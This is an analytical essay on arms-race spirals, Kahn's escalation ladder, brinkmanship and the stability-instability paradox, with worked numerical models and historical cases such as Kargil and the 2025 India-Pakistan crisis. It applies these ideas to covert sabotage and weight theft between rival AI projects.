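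Talk can help even though messages are free to send and every government wants the other side not to arm. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, governments with very low or high costs of arming send a conciliatory message, and those in between send an aggressive one. The governments in between dislike uncertainty most, and sending the aggressive message lets them predict what the other side will do, because both sides refrain after two aggressive messages and both arm after one of each. After two conciliatory messages, the high-cost governments refrain and take the small risk that the other side is lying. If committed aggressors are rare enough, talk reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

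The aggressive message is a strange way to reach mutual restraint, and it is hard to be confident that real governments would coordinate on such a code. Baliga and Sjöström also describe a limit that matters for sabotage. Talk helps when governments are unsure of each other's motives, but it cannot solve the problem if the cause is an unreliable warning system, because a sincere promise not to attack does not stop a false alarm.

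### Fighting that stops being informative

The models so far explain how spirals start. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) also explains how they end. In its model, two groups take turns to act, with a new leader each time. Each leader sees a signal of the other group's latest move but does not know how any conflict began. A peaceful act looks hostile with probability π, while a hostile act never looks peaceful. One group may be inherently aggressive, with prior probability μ<sub>0</sub>.

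In the first period, a hostile signal can only mean that the other group is aggressive or that somebody has just misread a peaceful act. By period *t* there have been *t* chances for a misreading, and any one of them could have started a spiral that is still going. A leader who sees hostility then should believe that the other group is aggressive with probability

$$\mu_t = \frac{\mu_0}{\mu_0 + (1-\mu_0)\left(1-(1-\pi)^t\right)}$$

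Suppose μ<sub>0</sub> = 10% and π = 5%. With the Stag Hunt payoffs above, a leader will risk a peaceful move if this probability is below about 30%.

| Period | Chance that a hostile-looking group is aggressive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 6 | 29.5% |

By period 6, the fighting has lasted long enough that two harmless groups would often be fighting too, so the leader can no longer infer much about the enemy from it. The leader therefore offers peace whatever the signal. If the other group is harmless and reads the offer correctly, the conflict ends and the count starts again.

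The limit here is 30% instead of 20% because the groups move in turn, so a peaceful opponent sees a first strike and responds to it. In their later chapter, Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that taking turns makes peace easier only if misreadings are rare enough, which with these payoffs means fewer than one in six.

When misreadings are rarer, each hostile signal is more convincing, so spirals become less frequent but last longer. With π at 1%, leaders wait until period 26 before they risk peace, and at 0.1% they wait about 250 periods. With these numbers, two harmless groups spend about 12% of their time in conflict however small π becomes. A government in a short race could easily run out of time before the fighting stopped being evidence of hostility.

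The fixed schedule comes from the assumption that leaders know how many periods have passed. If they don't, each one offers peace with a constant probability, which resembles generous tit-for-tat. But a leader who knew that the other side had misread a peaceful act by the leader's own group would understand the hostility and offer peace at once. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare different kinds of information in the later chapter. If both sides can see when a misreading has happened, two harmless states eventually learn to trust each other. If each side sees only its own signals, they can fall into permanent conflict, and if they also forget the past, conflict comes and goes.

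*Cycles of Conflict* gives Colombia as a real example. A civil war that began there in 1948 led to a power-sharing agreement in 1957. One historian credits the party leaders with learning the value of compromise, but also mentions their horror at the violence. Exhaustion could produce the same ending without changing either side's beliefs, and the paper leaves distinguishing learning from exhaustion to later empirical work.

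### Do spirals need irrational leaders?

Jervis attributed spirals largely to leaders who do not understand the security dilemma. He describes a 1949 Senate hearing at which Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a country planning aggression had any reason to fear the new NATO alliance. On that view, a Soviet objection to NATO was itself evidence of aggressive intent.

In the earlier example, a security-seeking B builds 40% of the time because it is sometimes afraid of A. If A makes this mistake and is convinced that B knows A is harmless, A might put that figure at 5%. B's build-up would then raise A's suspicion from 20% to 82%, instead of to 36%. Bias can therefore make a spiral much worse, but the models of Kydd, Baliga and Sjöström, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky all produce one without it. Another set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare uses "spiral model" only for conflicts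 that misperception feeds, and calls those that come from competition for security "tragic spirals". The difference matters for policy because better judgement would stop the first kind, while stopping the second requires better information or different payoffs.

Researchers disagree about how common tragic spirals are. Kydd concluded in a 2005 book that they are "likely to be a small proportion of observed conflicts", especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this holds for a single encounter but not necessarily for a long rivalry, where conflict can remain frequent even as misreadings become very rare. Their argument is more relevant to repeated sabotage, although it depends on how much each government knows about the start of the exchange.

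### Aggressors who welcome reassurance

Hitler is the standard case against conciliation. Jervis writes that British leaders believed Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about what had caused the First World War. In 1935 they signed an agreement that limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. Baliga and Sjöström call Hitler's approach an "insincere dovish strategy" and quote Goebbels boasting in 1940 that Germany's enemies had let it pass safely through the period when it was weak.

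The formal models include aggressors but offer no reliable protection against them. In the equilibrium with messages, aggressors always claim to be peaceful, and the others believe them only because aggressors are rare. In *Cycles of Conflict*, an aggressive group gets to attack unopposed each time the other side tests for peace, which happens once every six periods in the example. A costly concession can expose an aggressor, but only one who is unwilling to make it in order to appear peaceful.

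Kydd also models the deterrence side in *Arms Races and Arms Control*. In that model, arms races happen because two states have a real conflict of interest and at least one may be unable to bear the cost of competing. This supports hawks' common complaint that arms control is hardest to achieve when it is most needed.

Payoffs matter as well as intentions. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that toughness on one side encourages toughness on the other if conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, toughness makes the other side more likely to back down, as the deterrence model assumes. Covert sabotage does little harm compared with war, and the first blow may destroy months of training, so sabotage seems closer to the conditions for a spiral.

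A state that can protect itself without threatening others has less need to guess what its rival wants. Backups and guards around a data centre would normally count as defensive in Jervis's sense, but in a race for AI dominance they may still alarm the rival because they also protect the project it fears.

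## Theory: Kahn's escalation ladder and the size of a reply

A government that decides to retaliate still has to choose how hard to hit. Corrupting a rival's data and bombing its data centre differ in kind as well as size, and a change of kind can alarm a government more than a change of size. The response ratio doesn't capture this difference because it places every reply on a smooth scale. The strategist Herman Kahn tried to put the choices in order in *On Escalation* (1965). His escalation ladder has 44 rungs in seven groups, separated by six thresholds. The Harvard Crimson's review of the book (1965) described a climb from "ostensible crisis", where neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to "spasm war", where a state fires its whole arsenal.

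| Rungs | Group | An example | Threshold above the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | Solemn declarations | Don't rock the boat |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Show of force | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Large conventional war | No nuclear use |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | Local nuclear war | Central sanctuary (the superpowers' homelands) |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | One demonstration strike on the enemy's homeland | Central war |
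| 32–38 | Military central wars | Attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces | City targeting |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | Spasm war | |

Kahn put sabotage low on the ladder, on rung 8, "harassing acts of violence", along with bombs planted by unidentified agents. Rung 15, "barely nuclear war", covers the use of a nuclear weapon by accident, without authority, or on purpose by a government that pretends it was an accident. Kahn placed this rung below the "no nuclear use" threshold, so he evidently thought that two governments could agree to treat an accident as not having crossed it.

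In a passage that the Hudson Institute reproduces in its collection of his writings, Kahn calls the ladder a convenient list of options. He did not offer it as a forecast, and he says that many paths lead from a minor crisis to all-out war, "none of which are necessarily or inexorably to be followed". According to Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon*, he had written about escalation in 1960 as though nobody would be able to control it, but the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 suggested that it could be controlled.

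Kahn also thought that a list of intermediate steps changed how people reacted. He used to ask audiences what the president would do if a Soviet strike destroyed New York. Around 1960, most of them expected a massive response without any investigation or message to Moscow. By 1965, the overwhelming majority wanted the president to use the hot line. This is weak evidence about presidents, because audiences are under no pressure to act, but it does suggest that people who have thought about the middle of the ladder are less likely to jump to the top after what may be an accident.

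### Escalation dominance

Kahn used the term escalation dominance for a capacity that gives one side "marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder", as quoted in War on the Rocks. In his last book, from 1984, he set a stricter test for American forces, that Soviet leaders should always prefer conciliation to further escalation. Derasat's *Why escalation dominance is not formal game theory but is still useful* defines a dominant state as one that, at each rung, can inflict more harm than its opponent, bear retaliation better, or credibly threaten a further step that the opponent cannot match without suffering disproportionately.

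A state with better hackers may dominate the region of the ladder where both sides corrupt each other's computers, but that does little good if its rival would answer with missiles that the state cannot defend against.

Dominance can end an exchange that began by mistake, because the weaker side will accept an undeserved blow without replying, but only if both sides agree on who is weaker. Derasat points out that the concept developed in a field that did not need mathematical precision. Two governments could each believe they would come out ahead at the next rung. Each would then keep replying and wait for the other to back down.

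War on the Rocks contrasts escalation dominance with flexible response, a policy of keeping options at many levels so that the adversary cannot predict where further escalation would lead. A government with a mild option can also use it to gain time. Time may be more useful than dominance to a victim that may have mistaken a hardware fault for an attack.

### Threats that leave something to chance

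Governments choose each step on Kahn's ladder. The economist Thomas Schelling was more interested in steps whose consequences governments do not fully control. Early theorists usually treated a nuclear crisis as a game of Chicken, in which war is the worst outcome for both players. Neither player would start a war deliberately, so neither can credibly threaten to. But a state can credibly threaten to do something that might get out of hand, which Schelling called the "threat that leaves something to chance".

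Robert Powell and others turned the idea into models of brinkmanship in the 1980s. Each escalation raises the chance of a disaster that neither side chooses, and the crisis ends when one side backs down or the disaster happens. Suppose that, compared with backing down, a state gains *V* if it wins and loses *D* in a disaster. If one more step would make the other side give way, the step is worth taking when its risk *r* satisfies

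$$r \le \frac{V}{V+D}$$

With *D* = 90, a state that values winning at 10 will accept a risk of up to 10%, and a rival that values it at 6 will accept up to 6.25%. If both knew these figures, the rival would give way at once. When each side is unsure of the other's limit, it may keep escalating to find out, and the risks accumulate. Six steps with risks of 1%, 2% and so on up to 6% carry a combined 19% chance of disaster, although no single step exceeds either side's limit. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the Cuban missile crisis as a dynamic game of Chicken of this general type.

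In brinkmanship, the possibility of error gives a threat its force, whereas in models of tit-for-tat errors only do damage. A state that made its weapons and command system perfectly safe would have nothing to threaten with. Kahn partly agreed, writing that fear of the other side's overreaction deters escalation more than the drawbacks of the escalation itself do.

Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, object that these models never specify how events get out of control, and instead have an impersonal player called "Nature" start the war. Schelling could leave the mechanisms vague, but covert sabotage has specific ones, such as software that spreads beyond its target. Kilgour and Zagare also object that the American and Soviet governments behaved very cautiously in their worst crises. This has some force, but leaders who took the risk seriously would also be expected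 to act cautiously. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that crises differ in how far the participants can control escalation and in how strong the incentive is to use nuclear weapons first. On this view, Kahn's deliberate climb and Schelling's slippery slope describe different crises.

### When limited conflict stays limited

Kilgour and Zagare use their own model, the Asymmetric Escalation Game, to examine whether two rational governments can fight at a low level and stop. The model leaves out chance and has one threshold. Challenger either accepts the status quo or starts a conflict. Defender can then concede, reply in kind, or escalate across the threshold. After a reply in kind, Challenger can keep the conflict at that level or escalate, and Defender then chooses whether to match the escalation or back down. If Defender escalates first, Challenger has the same choice.

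Each government knows how bad each level of fighting would be for itself but is unsure how bad it would be for the other. Kilgour and Zagare use the payoffs below for illustration. "Willing" means that a government would rather fight at a given level than give in.

| Outcome | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 60 | 100 |
| Defender concedes | 100 | 50 |
| Limited conflict | 40 | 60 if willing, 40 if not |
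| Challenger escalates and wins | 45 | 20 |
| Defender escalates and wins | 20 | 90 |
| All-out conflict | 25 if willing, 0 if not | 30 if willing, 0 if not |

With these preferences, a limited conflict can occur only if one side's choice surprises the other. If each side knew the other's preferences, Challenger would either leave the status quo alone or start a conflict that it knew Defender would concede, so there would be no fighting.

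Suppose Defender is willing to fight at the lower level with probability *p* and, independently, at the higher level with the same probability. If Challenger expects unwilling Defenders to concede, starting a conflict is worth 100(1 − *p*) + 40*p* to it, which beats the status quo's 60 if *p* is below two thirds. If Defender unexpectedly replies, a willing Challenger gets 40 by stopping. By escalating, it gets 45 if Defender backs down and 25 if Defender fights. It therefore escalates only if it thinks Defender will fight with a probability below one quarter.

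The table gives the outcomes that follow from these payoffs when 90% of Challengers are willing to fight an all-out war.

| *p* | Status quo | Defender concedes | Limited conflict | Challenger escalates and wins | All-out conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 84% | 12% | 3% | 1% |
| 40% | 0 | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 40%, a reply in kind persuades Challenger that Defender might well go further, so the conflict always stays limited. At 20%, some Defenders who would never fight an all-out war reply as a bluff. Challenger sometimes escalates in response, and an escalation spiral follows if Defender was not bluffing. Raising *p* makes Defender look firmer at both levels. Limited conflicts become more common before they disappear. All-out conflict disappears sooner, because Challenger stops escalating once it puts the chance that Defender would fight at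 the higher level above one quarter. If Challenger knows that Defender has no usable low-level reply, as with the American threat of "massive retaliation" in the 1950s, limited conflict never occurs in this model.

Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, applies the game to two crises. In 1962, Khrushchev came to believe that the United States was prepared to remove the missiles from Cuba by force, and he settled. In 1914, Russia answered Austria's attack on Serbia with a partial mobilisation. Austrian leaders wrongly thought Russia would go no further, and they pressed on. The model fits both cases, partly because a historian can choose the beliefs that make it fit. It is also less decisive than it appears in the table, because every set of beliefs that allows a limited conflict also allows another equilibrium in which no limited conflict occurs, for instance because Defender always concedes.

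A more basic difficulty for covert sabotage is that Kilgour and Zagare assume both sides always know whether anyone has crossed the threshold. Challenger can be wrong about Defender's willingness to fight but never about what Defender did. If one reply in twenty crossed the threshold by accident, perhaps because malware meant for one cluster also shut down a hospital, a willing Challenger in the 40% row would escalate in response. The chance of all-out conflict in that row would then rise from zero to 1.8%, which is higher than the risk from bluffing in the row above.

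### Replying at 1.2 times the harm

Kilgour and Zagare's players cross the threshold in a single step. Two governments can also drift across it. Suppose A accidentally does one unit of damage to B, and from then on each side replies with 1.2 times the harm it perceives. Both measure harm correctly, and a threshold lies at ten units, where sabotage becomes something that neither public would accept. The *n*th reply does 1.2<sup>*n*</sup> units of damage, so it crosses the threshold when

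$$n \ge \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.2} \approx 12.6$$

The twelfth reply does 8.9 units of damage and the thirteenth does 10.7, which passes the threshold of ten. If each reply takes a month to prepare, the two sides have just over a year to notice that they are approaching the threshold. If the threshold applies to accumulated damage instead, they have six months, because the sixth reply brings the total above ten units.

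If both governments cap replies at parity, no reply exceeds the harm that provoked it. Every attack then does one unit of damage, and the exchange never reaches the threshold. It also never ends, because the cap sets the response ratio at exactly 1.

The cap's effect also depends on how losses are measured. Victims may overestimate their losses, for example by counting months of security checks that the attacker never thought about. If both sides overestimate by 20%, an exchange capped at perceived parity grows as fast as the uncapped one above, in which both sides measured correctly.

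| Reply as a share of perceived harm | If perception is accurate | If each side overestimates by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 120% | Crosses at the 13th reply | Crosses at the 7th reply |
| 100% | Continues at one unit | Crosses at the 13th reply |
| 80% | Fades, with 5 units of damage in all | Fades, with 25 units in all |

Random errors matter even when they are not biased. Suppose both sides aim for parity, but each reply is either 20% too large or 20% too small, with equal probability. Most exchanges die away, because an increase of 20% followed by a cut of 20% leaves 96% of the original, but between 8% and 10% of all exchanges cross the tenfold threshold first. The average attack stays at one unit, which is the average if about one exchange in ten reaches size ten and the others fade to nothing.

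One government alone can slow the growth, but it must reply below parity to stop it. If A caps its replies at parity and B continues to reply with 1.2 times the harm it suffers, the exchange crosses the threshold at the 25th reply instead of the 13th. To stop the growth, A must reply with no more than 83% of the harm it suffers.

A cap at 80% would still deter under the standard payoffs, which require a reply that inflicts at least two thirds of the loss from an attack. Zagare's work also supports modest replies, because past a certain point more severity adds nothing to deterrence and may make a threat harder to believe. The threat still has to hurt enough that the rival prefers the status quo. Zagare recommends reciprocity, with an offer to cooperate if the other side does. But his models assume accurate observation, so they do not show that exact reciprocity is safe when governments misjudge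 how much damage they have done.

### Do rivals climb the same ladder?

The calculation assumes that both sides measure harm on the same scale, and the most common objection to Kahn is that his ladder assumes this too. *What Kahn Got Wrong* (2026), an essay on the site Tau Zero, criticizes the ladder for assuming that both sides read each signal in the same way. Suppose A thinks corrupting a training run is worse than cutting the power to a data centre for a day, and B thinks the opposite. B corrupts one of A's runs. A cuts B's power, which A considers a milder reply but B considers an escalation. B then corrupts another run, confident that it is showing restraint. After four attacks, each government believes that it has been calming things down while the other escalates.

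Some acts have no obvious place on the ladder. The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* gives as an example the American response to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which combined more military aid with a promise not to send troops. A government judging whether the United States had moved up or down would have had to decide whether to go by the aid or the promise.

Mixing cyber and physical attacks makes the problem worse because there is no fixed way to compare a month of lost training with a burnt-out transformer. Suppose A attacks only physically and B only through computers. A treats one unit of physical damage as equal to one unit of cyber damage, while B treats it as equal to 1.44. Each replies with what it considers equal damage. B answers one physical unit with 1.44 cyber units, A answers those with 1.44 physical units, and B's next reply is already 2.07. B's cyberattacks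 pass ten units at the 13th reply, just as they would if each side had replied with 1.2 times the damage it received. This disagreement would also affect a ladder designed for AI rivalry, such as the one in MAIM that climbs from covert sabotage to physical strikes.

Agreement on the rungs creates a different weakness. If everyone knows that a government will not respond to damage below ten units, a rival can do nine units of damage as often as it likes. The stability–instability paradox extends this argument to nuclear deterrence. To discourage such attacks, the government can reply to small attacks too while keeping the threshold for larger ones. It can also keep the threshold vague, but a rival trying to stay below it may then cross it by mistake.

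Kahn defended thresholds on the grounds that governments need somewhere to stop. He thought the line between using and not using nuclear weapons was better than any other because it was low on the scale of violence, sanctified by convention and easy to understand. He didn't mind that the line was arbitrary, because he believed that limited war is artificial almost by definition and that more artificial limits are clearer and perhaps more reliable. Governments can agree on whether a missile has hit a building even if they disagree about the value of a lost month.

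A shared threshold does not by itself end the fighting. If both sides in the 1.2 example refuse to go above ten units, the exchange grows for twelve replies and then continues at about ten times its original size. A threshold of two units would stop the growth at the fourth reply. Because a lower threshold keeps the exchange smaller, governments have reason to settle on one early, while an accident is still small enough to fall below it.

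They also have reason to preserve existing lines. Kahn warned that a convention can rarely be restored once destroyed, though he did not think a single violation would destroy it. He expected uncontrolled escalation to be more likely after the second or third use of nuclear weapons than after the first. If the same is true of attacks on data centres, a government hit by a possibly accidental attack can still treat the line as intact, and has more to gain by doing so than by being the second to cross it.

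## The stability–instability paradox in theory, history and AI rivalry

According to the stability–instability paradox, a stable deterrent against nuclear war makes smaller attacks safer and more common. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, trace the idea to the military writer Basil Liddell Hart in 1956, but the usual source is a 1965 essay by the political scientist Glenn Snyder.

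1. Each side could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear first strike.
2. Neither will therefore choose nuclear war over anything less than its own survival.
3. Both know this, so neither believes a threat to answer a small attack with nuclear weapons.
4. A state planning a small attack has to fear only a reply at the same level.
5. A state that expects to win at that level will attack more often than it would if it feared nuclear war.

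The argument assumes that the state that wants to change the status quo is also the stronger one in a limited fight. Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, points out that NATO saw Europe this way in the 1950s. In 1955, NATO had fewer than 25 effective divisions there, against about 30 Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe and at least 60 more in the western Soviet Union. The United States responded by deliberately making escalation more likely, stationing troops and nuclear weapons where a Soviet invasion would run into them.

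Robert Jervis summarised the paradox so neatly that Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia* quotes him for it, but he did not accept the conclusion. His objection, as Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) report in *No paradox here?*, was that a challenger could not be sure "the situation would remain under control". Let *r* be the chance that a small attack grows into a disaster costing *D*. The attack then pays only if

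$$g > pc + rD$$

where *g* is the gain and *pc* the expected cost of a reply at the same level. Suppose *g* is 4, *pc* is 3 and nuclear war would cost 1,000. A risk of one in a thousand is enough to cancel the profit.

A small risk of nuclear war may discourage an attack, but it may also encourage one by discouraging retaliation, because the victim would risk the same disaster by hitting back.

### Force against risk

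Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, models a challenger deciding how much conventional force to use. More force improves its chance of winning if the fighting stays limited, but also makes nuclear war more likely. The defender then decides whether to resist in a way that adds to the risk. Powell finds that a sharper trade-off between power and risk makes large conflicts less likely and small ones more likely.

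In a much simpler example than Powell's, a weak state spends 3 on a raid and seizes land worth 10 to each side. The stronger defender uses a share *f* of its forces to take the land back and succeeds with probability *f*. The chance of a disaster, in which each side would lose 90, is *sf*², where *s* is the chance at full force. The defender expects to gain 10*f* − 90*sf*², which is greatest at *f* = 1/(18*s*), or at full force if that number is above 1.

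| Risk at full force (*s*) | Share of force the defender uses | Chance of disaster | Raider's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | −3 |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | −7.5 |
| 10% | 56% | 3.1% | −1.3 |
| 20% | 28% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 14% | 0.8% | 4.9 |

Raiding is worthwhile only in the last two rows, where full-scale retaliation would be so dangerous that the defender holds most of its force back. Snyder predicts nearly the reverse, with more small attacks when escalation is unlikely. Powell expects more when it is likely, yet both arguments are called the stability–instability paradox. The arguments differ in who attacks. A strong challenger benefits from a low nuclear risk, while a weak one needs the risk to keep the defender from using its full strength. Even a weak state will not raid if the raid itself is dangerous enough. A 6% risk of disaster from the raid alone would lower the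 challenger's expected payoff by 5.4 and make every raid in the table a loss.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, disputes the assumption that more force always means more risk. Accidents take time to happen, and evenly matched armies fight for longer. If *n* is the rate at which fighting turns nuclear, *α* scales the rate at which it ends conventionally, and *w* here stands for the defender's chance of winning, the chance that a conflict ends in a nuclear exchange is

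$$\frac{n}{n+\dfrac{\alpha}{w(1-w)}}$$

With *n* = 0.02 and *α* = 0.05, an even fight has a 9% chance of turning nuclear. If the defender sends enough troops to win nine times in ten, the chance falls to 3.5%. Schram uses this to explain why the Soviet Union sent 30,000 troops to crush the Hungarian revolution in 1956 instead of holding back for fear of Western intervention. So a government worried about escalation may use less force or much more, depending on which it thinks will end the fighting sooner.

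### What the statistics can support

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared pairs of states across the international system. When both states had nuclear weapons, the odds of war between them were much lower, but they took more risks in lower-level disputes, as Snyder would expect.

In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller (2013) reanalysed the data behind an earlier estimate that nuclear pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. They say a computational error inflated the estimate several million times. With other methods, they found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than non-nuclear pairs. Nuclear pairs were also no more likely to clash at low levels, once the analysis accounted for how often each pair had clashed before both had the bomb. The reanalysis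 removes the support for a huge effect, but wars between nuclear powers are so rare that a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

Both studies rely on comparisons with pairs such as Tanzania and Turkey, which have little to fight about. Snyder's claim was about the stability of the balance between states that already have nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Trager therefore looked only at nuclear pairs, from 1950 to 1992, and called a pair stable if each state could reach the other's homeland with nuclear weapons. In their draft, a move from instability to stability raises the chance of a militarised dispute by 950%. But there were only 46 disputes, and the count includes threats and shows of force. The result could also arise because states build missiles to reach countries they already quarrel with. Kroenig and Trager report evidence against this explanation, but with so few disputes it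 is hard to be sure.

Bailo and Goldsmith used a different method, synthetic control. They built an artificial, non-nuclear "India–Pakistan" from other rivalries, mostly Egypt–Israel (57%) and Greece–Turkey (32%), weighted so that its conflict record before 1990 resembled the real one. After 1990, when they count both countries as nuclear powers, conflict between the real India and Pakistan rose well above the artificial version. They found no such rise for China and India after 1988. For North Korea and the United States after 2006, conflict was lower than in the artificial version, although the data covered only four years.

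India and Pakistan also account for about a quarter of all the conflict between nuclear pairs in Bailo and Goldsmith's figures, but under 2% of the years observed. An insurgency broke out in Indian Kashmir in the late 1980s, after what Kapur describes as decades of Indian misrule, and synthetic control cannot separate its effect from that of the bomb, which came at almost the same time. The statistics thus give little support to a general paradox, and much of the case for it rests on this one pair of countries.

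### Kargil, 1999

In 1999, the year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers posing as irregular fighters crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. They occupied a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front near Kargil. More than 1,000 people died in the battle that followed. India fought for about eight weeks to drive the soldiers out but kept its forces on its own side of the line.

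The political scientist Šumit Ganguly thinks this closely fits the paradox. Kapur thinks it shows the opposite of Snyder's logic. In his view, if nuclear escalation had been very unlikely, Pakistan would have been reckless to attack, because India could have fielded roughly 28 divisions against Pakistan's 21 within six weeks. Pakistan could be bold because India feared that a full-scale reply might lead to nuclear escalation, as in the lower rows of the table above.

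Others doubt that nuclear weapons explain much. India's army chief at the time, V. P. Malik, said that India stayed behind the Line of Control to win international support. Ganguly replies that an angry public and a coming election would have outweighed foreign opinion. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence cannot settle the question. CISAC's *Conditional restraint* argues that Kargil is not a case of nuclear deterrence, and War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* disputes that the bomb encouraged Pakistan to attack. Pakistan had gone to war over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, before either country had the bomb, so its willingness to try again in 1999 is weak evidence that the bomb made it bolder. India's restraint is stronger evidence that nuclear weapons mattered, but Malik's explanation would account for that too.

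### From Kargil to May 2025

India's later replies went further each time. Pearls and Irritations' *India–Pakistan conflict tests the limits of nuclear deterrence* describes an old tacit limit that kept official military action inside Kashmir. In 2016, India struck targets in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. In 2019, it bombed a site at Balakot, just inside Pakistan proper, and in 2025 it hit Punjab, Pakistan's heartland.

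The 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan began with a dispute over who was responsible for an attack. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. A little-known militant group claimed the attack and then withdrew the claim. India blamed Pakistan, and Pakistan called the attack a false flag. Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*, which is critical of India's case, says that India shared no evidence with Pakistan or anyone else. On the night of 6 May, India struck nine sites that it said militants used, according to Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis*. Several rounds of missile and drone attacks followed before the fighting stopped on 10 May. Some commentators call it the 88-Hour War, according to Stimson Center's *Four Days in May*.

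Modern War Institute's *The Logics of Military Force* treats the rivalry between India and Pakistan since 1998 as an example of the paradox, because nuclear weapons can prevent major conflict while increasing minor conflict. But the May 2025 crisis also fits Jervis's objection that minor conflicts can escalate. An attack by a handful of gunmen led within three weeks to missile strikes deep inside two nuclear powers. If containment counts as evidence for the paradox and escalation as evidence for Jervis's objection, this crisis cannot be used to choose between them, because it escalated and then stopped.

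The lessons the two governments drew from the crisis may matter more. South Asian Voices (2025) reports that both claimed victory, and that India believes it has established a "new normal" of responding to any terrorist attack with Pakistani links. A militant group that wants a war therefore has reason to think that such an attack would start one. *A Year After Operation Sindoor* (2026) lists shorter timelines and the perception that escalation can be controlled among the dangers of the next crisis. In the example above, a defender that believes the risk at full force is 5% will use everything it has. If the true figure is 20%, it runs a 20% risk of disaster, when it would have accepted only 1.5% had it known. A few crises that end well are poor evidence about a risk of that size, because with a 20% risk each time, three in a row would still end safely about half the time.

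Pakistan's nuclear thresholds are also easy to misjudge. The Caravan's *Foggy Slope to Armageddon* lists four: the loss of significant territory, heavy military losses, economic strangulation and political destabilisation. After the Pahalgam attack, India suspended the treaty governing the shared waters of the Indus. An Indian official might see that as a step short of force, while a Pakistani official might see it as the beginning of economic strangulation.

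### Cyber operations

Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke extended the paradox to cyberspace in their 2018 chapter *Coercion through Cyberspace*. States constantly spy on, steal from and harass one another online, but they rarely cause serious destruction. Lindsay and Gartzke argue that fear of retaliation, including conventional military retaliation, restrains serious attacks, while minor ones are seldom worth risking a crisis over. Lindsay had argued in 2015 that attribution improves as the stakes rise, because a badly hurt victim investigates harder and an ambitious operation leaves more clues.

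If larger attacks are easier to trace, the threat of retaliation would favour small attacks even without a sharp threshold. Suppose an attack worth *x* to the attacker has a probability of *x*/10 of being traced, and the victim then inflicts a loss of 2*x*. The attacker's expected gain is *x* − 0.2*x*², which is negative above 5 units and greatest at 2.5, where the victim traces one attack in four. Retaliation therefore deters large attacks, but the attacker still gains from repeated modest ones.

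The observed pattern alone does not prove that deterrence at the upper level caused it. Serious cyberattacks are difficult to carry out, and a spy who breaks a network loses access to it, so states might show the same restraint even if nobody threatened retaliation.

### Theft, tampering and slow degradation in an AI race

Suppose that under MAIM the threat of strikes on data centres deters an open bid for dominance. A rival could still steal a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief needs to run a copy), tamper with its data, or slow the work by a few per cent. If the victim would lose 100 in an exchange of strikes but only 5 from a theft, its threat to answer theft with strikes is hard to believe. To that extent Snyder's argument applies to AI, and small attacks become safer for the attacker.

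Powell's *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state facing a nuclear-armed adversary needs a limited option that achieves something without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect. Tampering that reduces a laboratory's progress by a tenth might be such an option, which would make it tempting.

But slow degradation can accumulate in a way that border fighting usually doesn't. Kargil left both nuclear arsenals intact. A laboratory that loses a tenth of its progress falls about five weeks behind in a year, which might decide a close race. A leading state that did this to its rival would be covertly bidding for dominance. Once the rival noticed, it would have reason to treat the whole campaign as having crossed the threshold, even though no single incident had. Theft by the trailing state instead narrows the gap and may give that state less reason to resort to bombing.

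### Is there a stable upper level?

Snyder's argument assumes two arsenals that can each survive a first strike. Mutual threats to strike data centres only partly match this situation. Each side could probably still retaliate after an attack, because its missiles and hackers do not depend on the cluster under attack. However, the losses may be unequal. If the leader's data centres are worth 100 and the follower's 40, the follower might welcome an exchange that destroys both, because it would wipe out the leader's advantage. In that case, the threat of mutual destruction would not deter the follower.

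If one side has an incentive to strike first, the other side gains one too. In Kroenig and Trager's model, a state that expects a first strike would rather launch its own. Both states can foresee this, so they avoid even a conventional war. That peace depends on both sides choosing whether to start a small conflict, and an accidental act of sabotage could start one that neither chose.

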